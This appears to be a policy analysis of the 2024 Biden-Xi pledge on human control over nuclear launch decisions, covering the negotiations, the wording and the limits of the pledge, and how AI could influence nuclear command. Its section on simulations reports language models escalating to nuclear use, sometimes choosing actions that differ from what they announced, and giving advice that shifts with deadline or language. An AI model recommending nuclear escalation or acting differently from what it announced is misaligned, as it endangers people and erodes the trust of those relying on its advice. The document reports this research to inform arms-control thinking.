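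According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks of AI, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from the American export controls that limit its access to advanced AI chips. Before the meeting, a senior American official had ruled that subject out. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," the official told reporters (Reuters, carried by TechCentral). The same official would not say whether the Americans would give priority to nuclear weapons.

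Four people who attended the meeting later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which they saw as one more attempt to hold China back. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part, doubts that the Chinese were as indifferent to the risks as they seemed. He says Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and sometimes say what they think.

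These recollections date from two years later, and the participants and officials quoted by name are American. But the two governments' accounts from May 2024 support the main point. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, an Associated Press story in the Star Tribune, quotes the White House as saying it raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". China's foreign ministry said it had taken "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure". Each government used the meeting to complain about something the other did not intend to change.

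The discussion of nuclear weapons may have gone better than the rest. According to The Japan Times, both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent nightmare scenarios such as a computer-triggered nuclear war. This is compatible with the later accounts, because a delegate can dismiss the general idea of AI escaping human control and still agree that a computer should not start a nuclear war. However, the two governments published no joint text or other commitment on the subject that spring.

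Outside observers were already puzzled that the pledge was so hard to negotiate. In the Star Tribune's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on AI and national power, said, "Ensuring strict human control over nuclear weapons seems a low bar to clear." He noted that China's military had never made the promise that the United States made in 2022.

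### Refusals before Lima, June to October 2024

In June the White House made China's refusal public. Asked about the Geneva talks at a conference that month, Chhabra restated the American position that autonomous systems should not be "getting near any decision to launch" a nuclear weapon (The Washington Times, 2024). He thought every country should sign up to that.

In July China announced that it was suspending arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This had little practical effect, since Beijing had been declining a second meeting for months. But it fitted Sullivan's complaint of the year before, because China was making talks on nuclear risk depend on American conduct in an unrelated dispute.

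The next refusal came at the second REAIM summit in Seoul, which adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" on military AI on 10 September. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries, including China, took part. About 60 endorsed the document, but China did not. As in 2023, Russia was not invited. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes the document's promise to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The allies had used this language in 2022, and the State Department had removed it from its own declaration less than a year before the summit.

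The nuclear passage is a plausible reason for China's rejection of the blueprint, as headlines at the time suggested, but the refusal alone does not prove it. China had joined the vaguer call to action in The Hague, which supports that explanation. However, the blueprint covered military AI in general, and about 40 other participants, most of which have no nuclear weapons, did not endorse it either. China may have objected to another part, or to endorsing a text of this kind at all.

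In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on the government's use of AI, which officials had been promising since June. It explicitly prohibited using AI to get around the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024). The memorandum was a presidential instruction to the American government and did not depend on what China did. By the time Biden met Xi in Lima, the United States had already written the rule into its nuclear policy, promised it jointly with two allies and repeated it in the memorandum, so the only new thing it could gain from the meeting was a Chinese promise.

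### How long the talks took

Work on the pledge began long before the 90-minute meeting in Lima where, according to Nover, Biden and Xi "hashed out the agreement". In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), Sullivan said that it "took us nearly a year to negotiate", though he has also said that it took more than a year.

The two figures are closer than they sound, because the Woodside and Lima meetings were a year and a day apart. Sullivan may be counting "nearly a year" from the first conversations after Woodside, and "more than a year" from the attempt to get a pledge at Woodside. Or he may be speaking loosely, since in the PBS interview he also places the Geneva talks, held in May, in the summer of 2024.

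Sullivan and Wang Yi most likely negotiated the pledge in their private conversations. The arms control talks had stopped after one meeting, and the AI talks in Geneva had ended in complaints. Sullivan told PBS about "a series of very high level engagements" with his Chinese counterpart, in which they prepared the proposal for AI talks that went to the two presidents. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the National Security Council, recalls that Sullivan discussed AI safety with Wang. Neither Sullivan nor Gewirtz has described the drafts that the two sides exchanged.

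The pledge took a year to negotiate, although it was one sentence long and required no change in American policy. If it had no downside for China, Beijing could presumably have agreed at Woodside, so the delay suggests that Chinese officials saw some disadvantage, or at least some risk, in agreeing. But the delay is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may simply have been in no hurry. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang accepted the need for some cooperation on AI but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

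### Why China hesitated

Sullivan's explanation, in the same interview, is that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Washington deepened this suspicion by asking for restraint in AI while cutting off China's supply of the chips needed to build it. A country that is behind has reason to fear that a limit will keep it there. Gewirtz gives a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a conversation published in May 2026. He recalls that Beijing first gave the American approach on AI safety a "cold shoulder" because it was unhappy about export controls and saw the competition over AI intensifying.

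The fear of holding back China's AI industry only partly explains the hesitation, because a pledge about launch decisions does not obviously do that. Chinese officials may also have worried that once they accepted that AI posed risks serious enough for a presidential promise, it would be harder to reject American requests for limits elsewhere. Some Americans have a similar worry about agreements with China. The Los Angeles Times reports that Washington now thinks earlier deals with Beijing, including those from the cybersecurity negotiations under Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage.

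China was also reluctant to discuss its arsenal. In their 2022 review, Pentagon officials complained of "little progress" in nuclear dialogue with Beijing "despite consistent U.S. efforts". A promise of human control reveals nothing about warheads or missiles, but an American negotiator could respond by asking which humans are in control, at which step, with what information and how much time. The answers would describe the Chinese command system, including how far China had moved towards launching on warning. China has the smaller arsenal, and uncertainty about such things helps protect its forces. This may help explain why the leaders finally agreed on a single sentence, with no talks on nuclear command attached.

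Russia also complicated the negotiations. It opposed similar language, and a Chinese pledge would leave it as the only one of the five recognised nuclear states without one. China had reasons to avoid embarrassing a close partner, particularly by accepting wording that the United States, Britain and France had written. But Russia cannot have had a veto, because China agreed in Lima without it.

China may have resisted the pledge because it wanted to keep the option of automating a launch, which would be the most important explanation for nuclear safety. No American official quoted here has said so, and experts told GZERO Media that China had earlier signalled at the United Nations that powerful weapons should stay under human control, though it avoided direct official statements about nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot rule out this explanation because of Chinese secrecy. Still, the simplest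 reading of the record is that Beijing objected less to the principle than to who proposed it, the setting and the possible follow-up.

If that is right, both readings of the Lima statement need some adjustment. Sceptics are probably right that China gave up no military plan. But it did set aside a diplomatic objection it had maintained for at least a year, while the export controls remained in place and its arms control talks with Washington were suspended.

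### Why Beijing agreed in the end

Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows for certain why Beijing agreed to the statement. Gewirtz, who worked on the American side, says Beijing came to see that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership, and that it saw "little downside". He leaves open "whether we wore them down or won them over". He is talking about AI safety as a topic for the two leaders, so his account may not explain why Beijing agreed on nuclear weapons.

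The form of the agreement may help explain why China declined one version in Seoul in September and accepted another in Lima in November. Xi made the promise in Lima as Biden's equal, in a statement that concerned only their two countries, whereas in Seoul China would have been one of about 60 governments endorsing somebody else's text. This is an inference from the timing.

The American election may also have played a part. Donald Trump had won on 5 November, so Lima was likely to be Biden's last meeting with Xi as president. Beijing could give a departing president something he wanted without facing further requests from him, or it may have hoped to put a modest agreement on record before a less predictable president took over. These motives could explain the final step, but if Sullivan's account of the timetable is right, the two sides had been working on the pledge since long before the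 election.

The wording was also narrower than in the allied promise of 2022 and the Seoul document, which covered actions around a decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision itself. A more limited promise would have been easier to accept for a government that did not want to discuss its sensors, software or launch procedures. It is not publicly known whether China asked for this wording or the United States offered it.

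## What the Lima statement says and how far it binds

The Lima statement is one sentence in the White House readout, in which Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China published its own versions within hours. These differ slightly from the American text and from each other, so the two governments may not have agreed to the same thing.

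### The wording in English and Chinese

In the Chinese-language account that Han and Yang filed from Lima for Xinhua, the state news agency, the pledge is the last clause of one long sentence about AI:

应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定

A close translation of the Chinese nuclear clause is "should maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence begins with the two heads of state affirming (确认) the need for more international cooperation on AI, but the nuclear clause has no subject of its own. It uses "should" (应) where the American text has "the need to". Out of context, the clause could mean that someone should uphold an earlier decision to let humans control nuclear weapons.

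The English readout removes that ambiguity. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), the presidents "stressed the need" for human control, and the rest of the sentence matches the American one word for word. About three and a half hours later, a spokesperson published a fuller account, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which uses "affirmed", like the White House version.

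| Text | Subject | Verb | Placement | Military AI sentence included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "The two leaders" | "affirmed the need" | Middle of the AI paragraph | Yes |
| Chinese-language readout | 两国元首, "the two heads of state" | 应, "should" | Last clause of the AI sentence | No |
| Ministry's English readout, 08:28 on 17 November | "The two Presidents" | "stressed the need" | End of the AI paragraph | No |
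| Ministry spokesperson's overview, 12:04 | "The two Presidents" | "affirmed the need" | Near the end of the AI paragraph, before military AI | Yes |

The choice of verb probably means little, since the ministry used both "stressed" and "affirmed" in one morning. The significance of the pledge's placement is more debatable. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines of Xi and Biden's last meeting* (2024) said that the first Chinese readout "relegated" the pledge to the final sentence of its main body, and suggested that this might reflect China's earlier reluctance. But that readout gives Xi's remarks first, then Biden's, then everything the two agreed on. The spokesperson's overview puts the agreed points before the disputes.

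The first Chinese readout also left out the need to address AI risks and improve AI safety, which the White House had included. By noon the spokesperson had added both, in nearly the same words and order as the American text. The close match suggests that officials had agreed on the whole AI passage in advance and that the ministry had shortened it for its first readout.

### What the presidents affirmed

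"Affirmed the need" is weaker than the language of some earlier pledges. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union undertook to maintain their safeguards, and in 2015 Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial gain. In Lima the presidents said that maintaining human control was necessary, but they did not say that they would maintain it. If one of their governments later automated its launch decision, it would be contradicting a view it had expressed, but not quite breaking a promise. A firmer verb might not have achieved much more. Reagan and Gorbachev used "will" when they renounced military superiority in 1985, and Reagan kept working on his missile shield.

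The word "maintain" implies that humans already control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so neither government had to change anything to comply. By using the word, Beijing also implied that humans control the decision in its own secret command system, which it had avoided discussing so directly before.

Neither the English nor the Chinese version specifies whose weapons the statement covers or which human should control them. The natural reading is that it covers the two countries' own weapons, but it could also be a general principle for every nuclear state. Control by a president, a general or a lieutenant would satisfy the wording.

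The phrase "the decision to use nuclear weapons" also covers less than the allied promise of 2022. It leaves out the steps before and after that decision, as well as the decision to stop using nuclear weapons, which the American version of the promise included.

In one respect, however, their sentence is broader than it looks, because it does not mention AI. A launch system built from simple sensors and timers would take the decision away from humans just as an AI model would. Only the surrounding sentences show that AI was the reason for the pledge. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English item on the Chinese government's website, reported that the presidents wanted "human control, instead of AI", over the decision. This is the agency's paraphrase, but it shows that Chinese state media understood the sentence as American officials did.

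### The sentence on military AI

The next sentence of the White House readout is about military AI in general. The leaders stressed the need to consider its potential risks carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The phrase "prudent and responsible" (慎重负责) probably came from the Chinese side. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had already urged all countries, especially major ones, to take this attitude to military AI, according to a paper China sent the United Nations in 2025, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. Yet the ministry left the sentence containing the phrase out of its first readout. Since it omitted wording that was probably China's own, the omissions in that readout are poor evidence of what Beijing disliked.

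The sentence rules out no weapon or use of AI, and each government can judge for itself whether it is being prudent. The 2023 initiative applied to both developing and using military AI, while the Lima sentence covers only development. The two governments may also mean different things by "prudent and responsible". In its 2025 paper, China explains that prudence and responsibility require major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" (绝对军事优势) through AI or to harm the legitimate security interests of others. American officials could hardly have accepted that as a description of their own policy, since they were restricting chip exports partly to protect a military lead, but they could accept "prudent and responsible" because neither government had to define it.

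The sentence on nuclear weapons is much more specific. It concerns a single decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, and the need for humans to control it, so an outsider can at least imagine an act that would contradict it.

### Legal and political status

Neither president signed anything in Lima on human control, and the two governments issued no joint document. Each published its own account. Neither account defines human control, provides a way to check compliance, sets an end date or describes what would happen if one side ignored the pledge. Neither schedules talks on the subject or assigns anyone to answer questions about it. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote in a commentary that the statement "is not binding" and that nothing guaranteed a formal agreement would follow. The group thought the two countries would have to define autonomy before they could reach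 one.

A year later, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) still found "limited clarity" on what states mean by human control, a human in the loop or a human "on the loop" (one who supervises a system and can intervene). Some experts also want human control to be real rather than nominal, which the presidents did not explicitly require. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, describes concern about the loss of "effective human control".

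The pledge has some political weight. Both governments published the same commitment and attributed it to both leaders, and the Chinese spokesperson listed it among the "common understandings" reached in Lima, so neither government could later claim that the other had made it up. But formally, the pledge has the same status as the principles on that list, such as preventing conflict and treating each other with respect, which also appear at the end of the White House readout.

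The pledge has no inspector or penalty, so it depends on each government's concern for its reputation. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, Xi warned Biden that if the United States always said one thing and did another, it would damage its own image and the trust between the two countries.

The pledge has no end date, so it cannot expire as New START did in February 2026, and nobody has to negotiate an extension. But a new American president could let it fade without having to withdraw from an agreement. The sentence attributes the view to the two leaders, and Biden had 65 days left in office when it was issued.

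### What Sullivan told reporters

At a press briefing in Lima the same day, Sullivan called the pledge "an important step forward" and said it was the first time the United States and China had made such a statement, according to the White House transcript. *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear decisions* (2024), an NPR report carried by New Hampshire Public Radio, described it as the first such statement by China.

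When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said of a handover of nuclear weapons to AI, "I don't believe there is an imminent risk of that." He described a more gradual danger, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said, and he presented the pledge, a "straightforward proposition" about human control, as a good place to do so.

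By this account, the pledge was mainly meant to get the two governments to agree on something about nuclear weapons and AI so that they could later attempt something harder, and was never meant to stop a plan that either military was pursuing. Sullivan said they were "building a foundation" for joint work on nuclear risk reduction and AI safety.

He was careful not to promise that this work would happen. When another reporter asked whether he meant arms control, he called the pledge a step in risk reduction, which he distinguished from arms control. There was no agreed plan for building on the pledge, and he said he was not "projecting that there will be further steps" and that it would be up to China whether to take any.

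Reporters also pressed Sullivan on why China had accepted in November what it had refused in Seoul in September. He would not speak for Beijing. He said only that there had been no such agreement at Woodside and there was one now, and left the reporters to "fill in the gaps".

Someone asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement or anything else from the meeting. "No, obviously not," Sullivan said, adding that the incoming administration would make its own decisions.

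### What else was on the table

Nobody mentioned human control of nuclear weapons when senior American officials previewed the meeting for reporters three days earlier, in the White House's *Background press call on the President's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Asked which one or two agreements Biden most wanted to secure, one official said there was "not a long list of outcomes or deliverables" and talked about keeping military and law enforcement channels open. The officials may have been keeping the pledge quiet, or the text may not have been final.

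One of them did mention another nuclear measure. In 2024, for the first time, each country had notified the other before launching an intercontinental missile. Sullivan had complained the year before that China would not give this kind of notice. Such notices require more of a government than the Lima statement does, and the other government can tell whether it has received them.

Biden and Xi met at Xi's hotel, their third meeting during Biden's presidency. They first spoke briefly in front of the cameras. According to the transcript of Biden's *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China in Lima, Peru* (2024), Biden mentioned the two countries' expert talks on AI risks, but neither president mentioned nuclear weapons. In his opening remarks, Xi also attacked American export controls, saying that a major country should not pursue "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's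 slogan for strict controls on a small number of sensitive technologies.

The disagreement continued in private. According to the Chinese spokesperson, Xi told Biden that the United States should not use national security as a pretext for "malicious moves" to contain other countries. Sullivan said that Biden had defended the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The outgoing administration would keep them until its term ended and urge the next one to do the same. The export controls had dominated the Geneva talks on AI in May. In Lima, the presidents repeated their positions on the controls but still affirmed the nuclear pledge. Neither government's account links the two subjects or suggests that one side gave way on chips in return for the other's agreement to the pledge.

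That is some evidence for the hopeful reading, but it is limited because officials had negotiated the pledge in advance. Only an unusually bad argument over chips in Lima would have undone it.

The two governments' accounts differ on many of the other topics discussed. The White House reported that Biden called for an end to "destabilizing" Chinese military activity around Taiwan. China's readout omits this but quotes Biden as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. When Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks, Xi said there was no evidence of any. Sullivan said Biden urged Xi to use China's influence to prevent more North Korean troops from going to Russia. According to China's readout, Xi defended his country's record on Ukraine as "fair and square". The agreed points included continued cooperation against illegal drugs, an area in which China had put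 55 dangerous substances under control.

### What would contradict the sentence

The table below shows whether actions that either government might take would contradict the sentence as written. It uses "contradict" rather than "violate" because the presidents affirmed a need and did not undertake an obligation. "Control" has its ordinary meaning because the presidents did not define it.

| Act | Would it contradict the sentence? | Reason |
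|---|---|---|
| A government lets software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons | Yes | A machine makes the decision |
| A government declares that human control is no longer necessary | Yes | It denies the need that its president affirmed |
| Leaders activate a system that will launch automatically if it detects nuclear explosions | Unclear | People choose to activate it, but the machine determines whether and when to fire |
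| A leader orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported an attack | No | A human still makes the decision |
| A leader picks the option that an AI system ranks first | No | The presidents did not require independent judgement |
| Machines transmit a leader's order and fire the missiles without crews | No | They carry out a decision that a human has made |
| A junior officer, not the top leadership, decides to launch | No | The presidents did not specify which human |
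| A president orders the first use of nuclear weapons | No | The sentence concerns who decides, not what they decide |
| A government builds more warheads or plans to launch on warning | No, if a human still decides | The sentence limits neither numbers nor timing |
| A government refuses to explain how its launch procedure works | No | Neither side promised to share information |
| An army lets AI choose targets for conventional drones | No | Only the vaguer sentence on military AI applies |

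## What human control leaves open inside nuclear command systems

A government could honour the Lima statement and still let AI influence a decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI could warn of an attack, rank the leader's options, shorten the time the leader has to think or act on authority that the leader granted in advance. It could also help one country find another's submarines and mobile missiles, which would give the other country a reason to launch early. A person would still make the decision in all of these cases except, arguably, when AI acts on advance authority.

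### An accurate alarm that is usually wrong

When a warning system reports an attack, the leader still decides whether to believe the report and how to respond. But engineers and officers have already decided what the software classifies as a missile, what confidence threshold triggers an alarm, and how much of the uncertainty appears on the screen.

These choices matter because nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good system will usually be wrong when it sounds the alarm. Suppose a system catches 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm in every 10,000 checks when there is no attack. Suppose also that a real attack is under way in one check out of ten million. Over ten million checks, the system can expect to catch 0.99 real attacks and to raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

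0.99 / (0.99 + 1,000) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. A leader who hears that the system is "99% accurate" may conclude that an attack is 99% certain. But the 99% is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and the leader needs the chance of an attack if there is an alarm.

The numbers are invented, but they aren't biased against the machine. At one check a minute, ten million checks take about 19 years, so the example assumes a nuclear attack about every two decades. False alarms would come about once a week. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

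| Case, over ten million checks | Real attacks caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| A hundred times fewer false alarms | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 0.98 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors must agree, but one false alarm in 100 fools both | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |
| One sensor in a severe crisis, with an attack in one check out of 10,000 | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |

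Adding a second sensor helps far more than improving the first, which is why the United States and Russia want two kinds of sensor to agree. But the benefit depends on the sensors' errors being different. If a single AI model interprets both feeds, one error in the model could corrupt both, and the fourth row shows that even a small overlap in errors removes most of the benefit.

In the last row, the sensor is no better than at the start. The alarm is more believable only because an attack was already more likely, at a rate of about one a week. The sensor cannot provide that background estimate, so a leader would have to make one, as Petrov did in 1983.

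AI could still make early warning safer. A model that cut false alarms by 99% would give officers far fewer chances to make a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, accepts that AI may improve detection and analysis, but warns that some automation may leave less time for verification and political judgement.

Engineers could measure part of that improvement, the false-alarm rate, because every ordinary day gives them more examples of what no attack looks like, but they cannot do the same for real attacks. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime may also not hold in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and perhaps jamming each other's sensors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness as "brittleness":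 a model's performance can drop sharply in conditions that differ from its training data, even if a person would consider the differences irrelevant.

### Software that ranks the options

Decision support is software that gathers, interprets or ranks information and options for a human who decides. In a nuclear crisis, it might estimate the casualties from each war plan and rank the plans. The leader would still choose, but the people who built the software would already have decided which plans appear, in what order, and what counts as a good result.

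Staff officers already narrow and rank a leader's options when they write war plans. But unlike an advisory model, an officer can be questioned by the leader about the ranking and held to the answer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that advisory systems can shape lethal decisions without carrying them out, and that an advisory model may drift over time in ways its operators cannot detect.

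Human control depends heavily on whether people defer to the machine, and military accidents show both too much trust and too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an established practice of relying on the system's automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

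Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. A supposed teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

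When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. That is plausible, but these figures measure reliance in general, which includes cases where someone changed a wrong answer on good advice and so did not show automation bias.

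The newer study measures responses to good and bad advice separately. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had taken it in 2022. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. In the trials where the advice was wrong, after adjustment for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

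Like the other group, the cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, so wrongly rejecting advice was much more common than wrongly following it. This weakens the fear that officers will follow whatever advice appears on a screen. The cadets' advantage in rejecting bad advice suggests that training might reduce automation bias, although the study cannot show that training caused the difference.

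The results may not carry over to nuclear command. Sorting aircraft is closer to a warning officer's job than to a president's, and nobody in the experiment believed that missiles were on the way. The experiment also tested only one form of automation bias, following bad advice, and not the other, failing to act because the system gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for nuclear warning because software that performs well for years would give officers less and less reason to check it.

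### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Other researchers have studied the advice itself by putting large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind products such as ChatGPT, into invented nuclear crises and recording the models' responses.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose from about 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

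At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind aimed at the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, which a rule that simulated accidents raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender.

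GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when there was a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This is the most worrying result for launch decisions, which must be made within minutes. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not isolate the effect of time.

The 95% figure comes from games whose rules rewarded escalation, so it is not an estimate of what would happen in a real crisis. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with enough territory won. The rules don't fully explain the results, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played a 40-turn game under the same rules and neither went beyond nuclear signalling.

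A larger study without a scoreboard found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. Seventy-six were about crisis escalation, and the researchers cast real nuclear-armed countries as the decision-makers. They asked every question five times with the options in random order and collected about 380,000 answers.

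In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Averaged across the models, the combined rate of threats and use was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies.

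The models often gave different answers when asked the same escalation question again. All five answers matched only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who asked once would see one confident recommendation and would not know that another run might have produced a different one.

A model's advice can also depend on the language in which it is prompted. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language tested. Touchent did not test Chinese, but an American evaluation in English might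 be a poor guide to how the same model would advise officers in Beijing.

These simulations cannot show how a real command system would behave. The researchers tested commercial models that had no classified data or military training, and no officers challenged the answers. Jensen and colleagues stress that multiple-choice questions do not resemble real use. They also had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether people would have been more cautious on the same questions. Payne expected newer versions to replace his models soon, and he writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

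There is good evidence that an AI adviser's advice could change with the deadline, the language or a second run of the same question, but little evidence that it would push a real president towards war. The Lima statement does not require anyone to check for such changes.

### Who gets the minutes that software saves

A leader who has only eight minutes still makes the decision, but war plans, missile flight times and the speed of the warning system set that limit in advance. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, argues that automation bias and faster decision cycles can erode human deliberation even when a person is formally in the loop.

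AI could also give leaders more time to think. If software cut the assessment of an alarm from five minutes to two, the leader could have three more minutes to decide. This is a serious argument, and it may well be right for a country that does not plan to launch on warning. But a military could instead use the saved minutes to strike sooner.

American experience with conventional weapons suggests that faster information does not automatically lead to longer deliberation. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to identify targets. Using it, 20 people in one army corps matched the performance of a targeting unit from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days, and it helped American forces attack thousands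 of targets quickly. However, those commanders had reasons to value speed that a president facing a nuclear alarm might not share.

The Pentagon also plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command networks. Integrating nuclear command, control and communications is one of five lines of effort in its strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network meant to link all the armed services. The strategy has three stages, "sense", "make sense" and "act". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes AI as central to the second stage, where it would organise and analyse incoming information with growing speed and autonomy.

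This plan gives AI no authority to launch, and it fits the American promise to keep a human in the loop. But it could add a conventional warning tool's mistakes to the information nuclear commanders see. Progress may be slow. The strategy dates from 2022, and in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide investment in the wider version of the network and measure its progress.

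Less information is available about China. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list ChatBIT, a command-support system that the Chinese army has demonstrated, alongside several American systems, but they do not connect it to nuclear forces. Jensen and colleagues count China among the seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, that have given some kind of assurance that people, not machines, will decide on nuclear use. Such assurances do not describe the software that warning officers use.

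China's possible move towards launching on warning would put its leaders under the most pressure to rely on such software. If an alert took four minutes to reach a command centre, and missile flight times were the same as for an attack on the United States, they would have roughly 26 minutes before a land-based missile arrived and 11 before one from a nearby submarine did. In that time they would have to assess the alarm, decide and send the order, and crews would have to launch the missiles. A commission gives the formal order, so several people might need to confer.

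China now stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers, so they could not be ready in that time. If that changes, its leaders will have a strong reason to want software that can determine within seconds whether an alarm is real. They could adopt it without contradicting what Xi affirmed in Lima.

### Authority granted in advance

A leader could also decide before a crisis that certain events should trigger a launch. The leader would set the conditions, targets and response in advance and decide whether to activate the system. The machine would then check whether the conditions had been met.

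Advance authority for commanders is an old idea, and Perimeter shows that a government can largely automate it with simple equipment. AI would make it possible to use vaguer conditions than a nuclear explosion, which simple sensors can detect. A model could be used to try to assess whether an attack was imminent or the national leadership had lost control, but such assessments leave much more room for error.

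*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that shrinking decision time could lead governments to delegate launch decisions to AI, and that this might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. The paper casts doubt on whether every nuclear power would respect a rule against delegation, despite the recent assurances. But it acknowledges that delegation could lead to more rational decisions, presumably because a machine doesn't panic.

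A model has no fear of death, but this may not be an advantage, because its choices can still change sharply under time pressure, as GPT-5.2's did in Payne's deadline games. A better argument for delegation is that a leader who is certain of retaliation after an attack has less reason to launch in haste beforehand. An automatic system might therefore make the human decision calmer, but at the risk of firing by mistake when nobody is left to stop it.

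Governments may also want automation for its effect on opponents. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz finding that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. To get this benefit, a government has to tell its opponent about the system. The Lima statement might matter a little here, since neither the United States nor China could advertise an automatic launch system without openly contradicting its own president. But a government that wanted only insurance against a surprise attack could still build one in secret.

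### AI that finds submarines and mobile missiles

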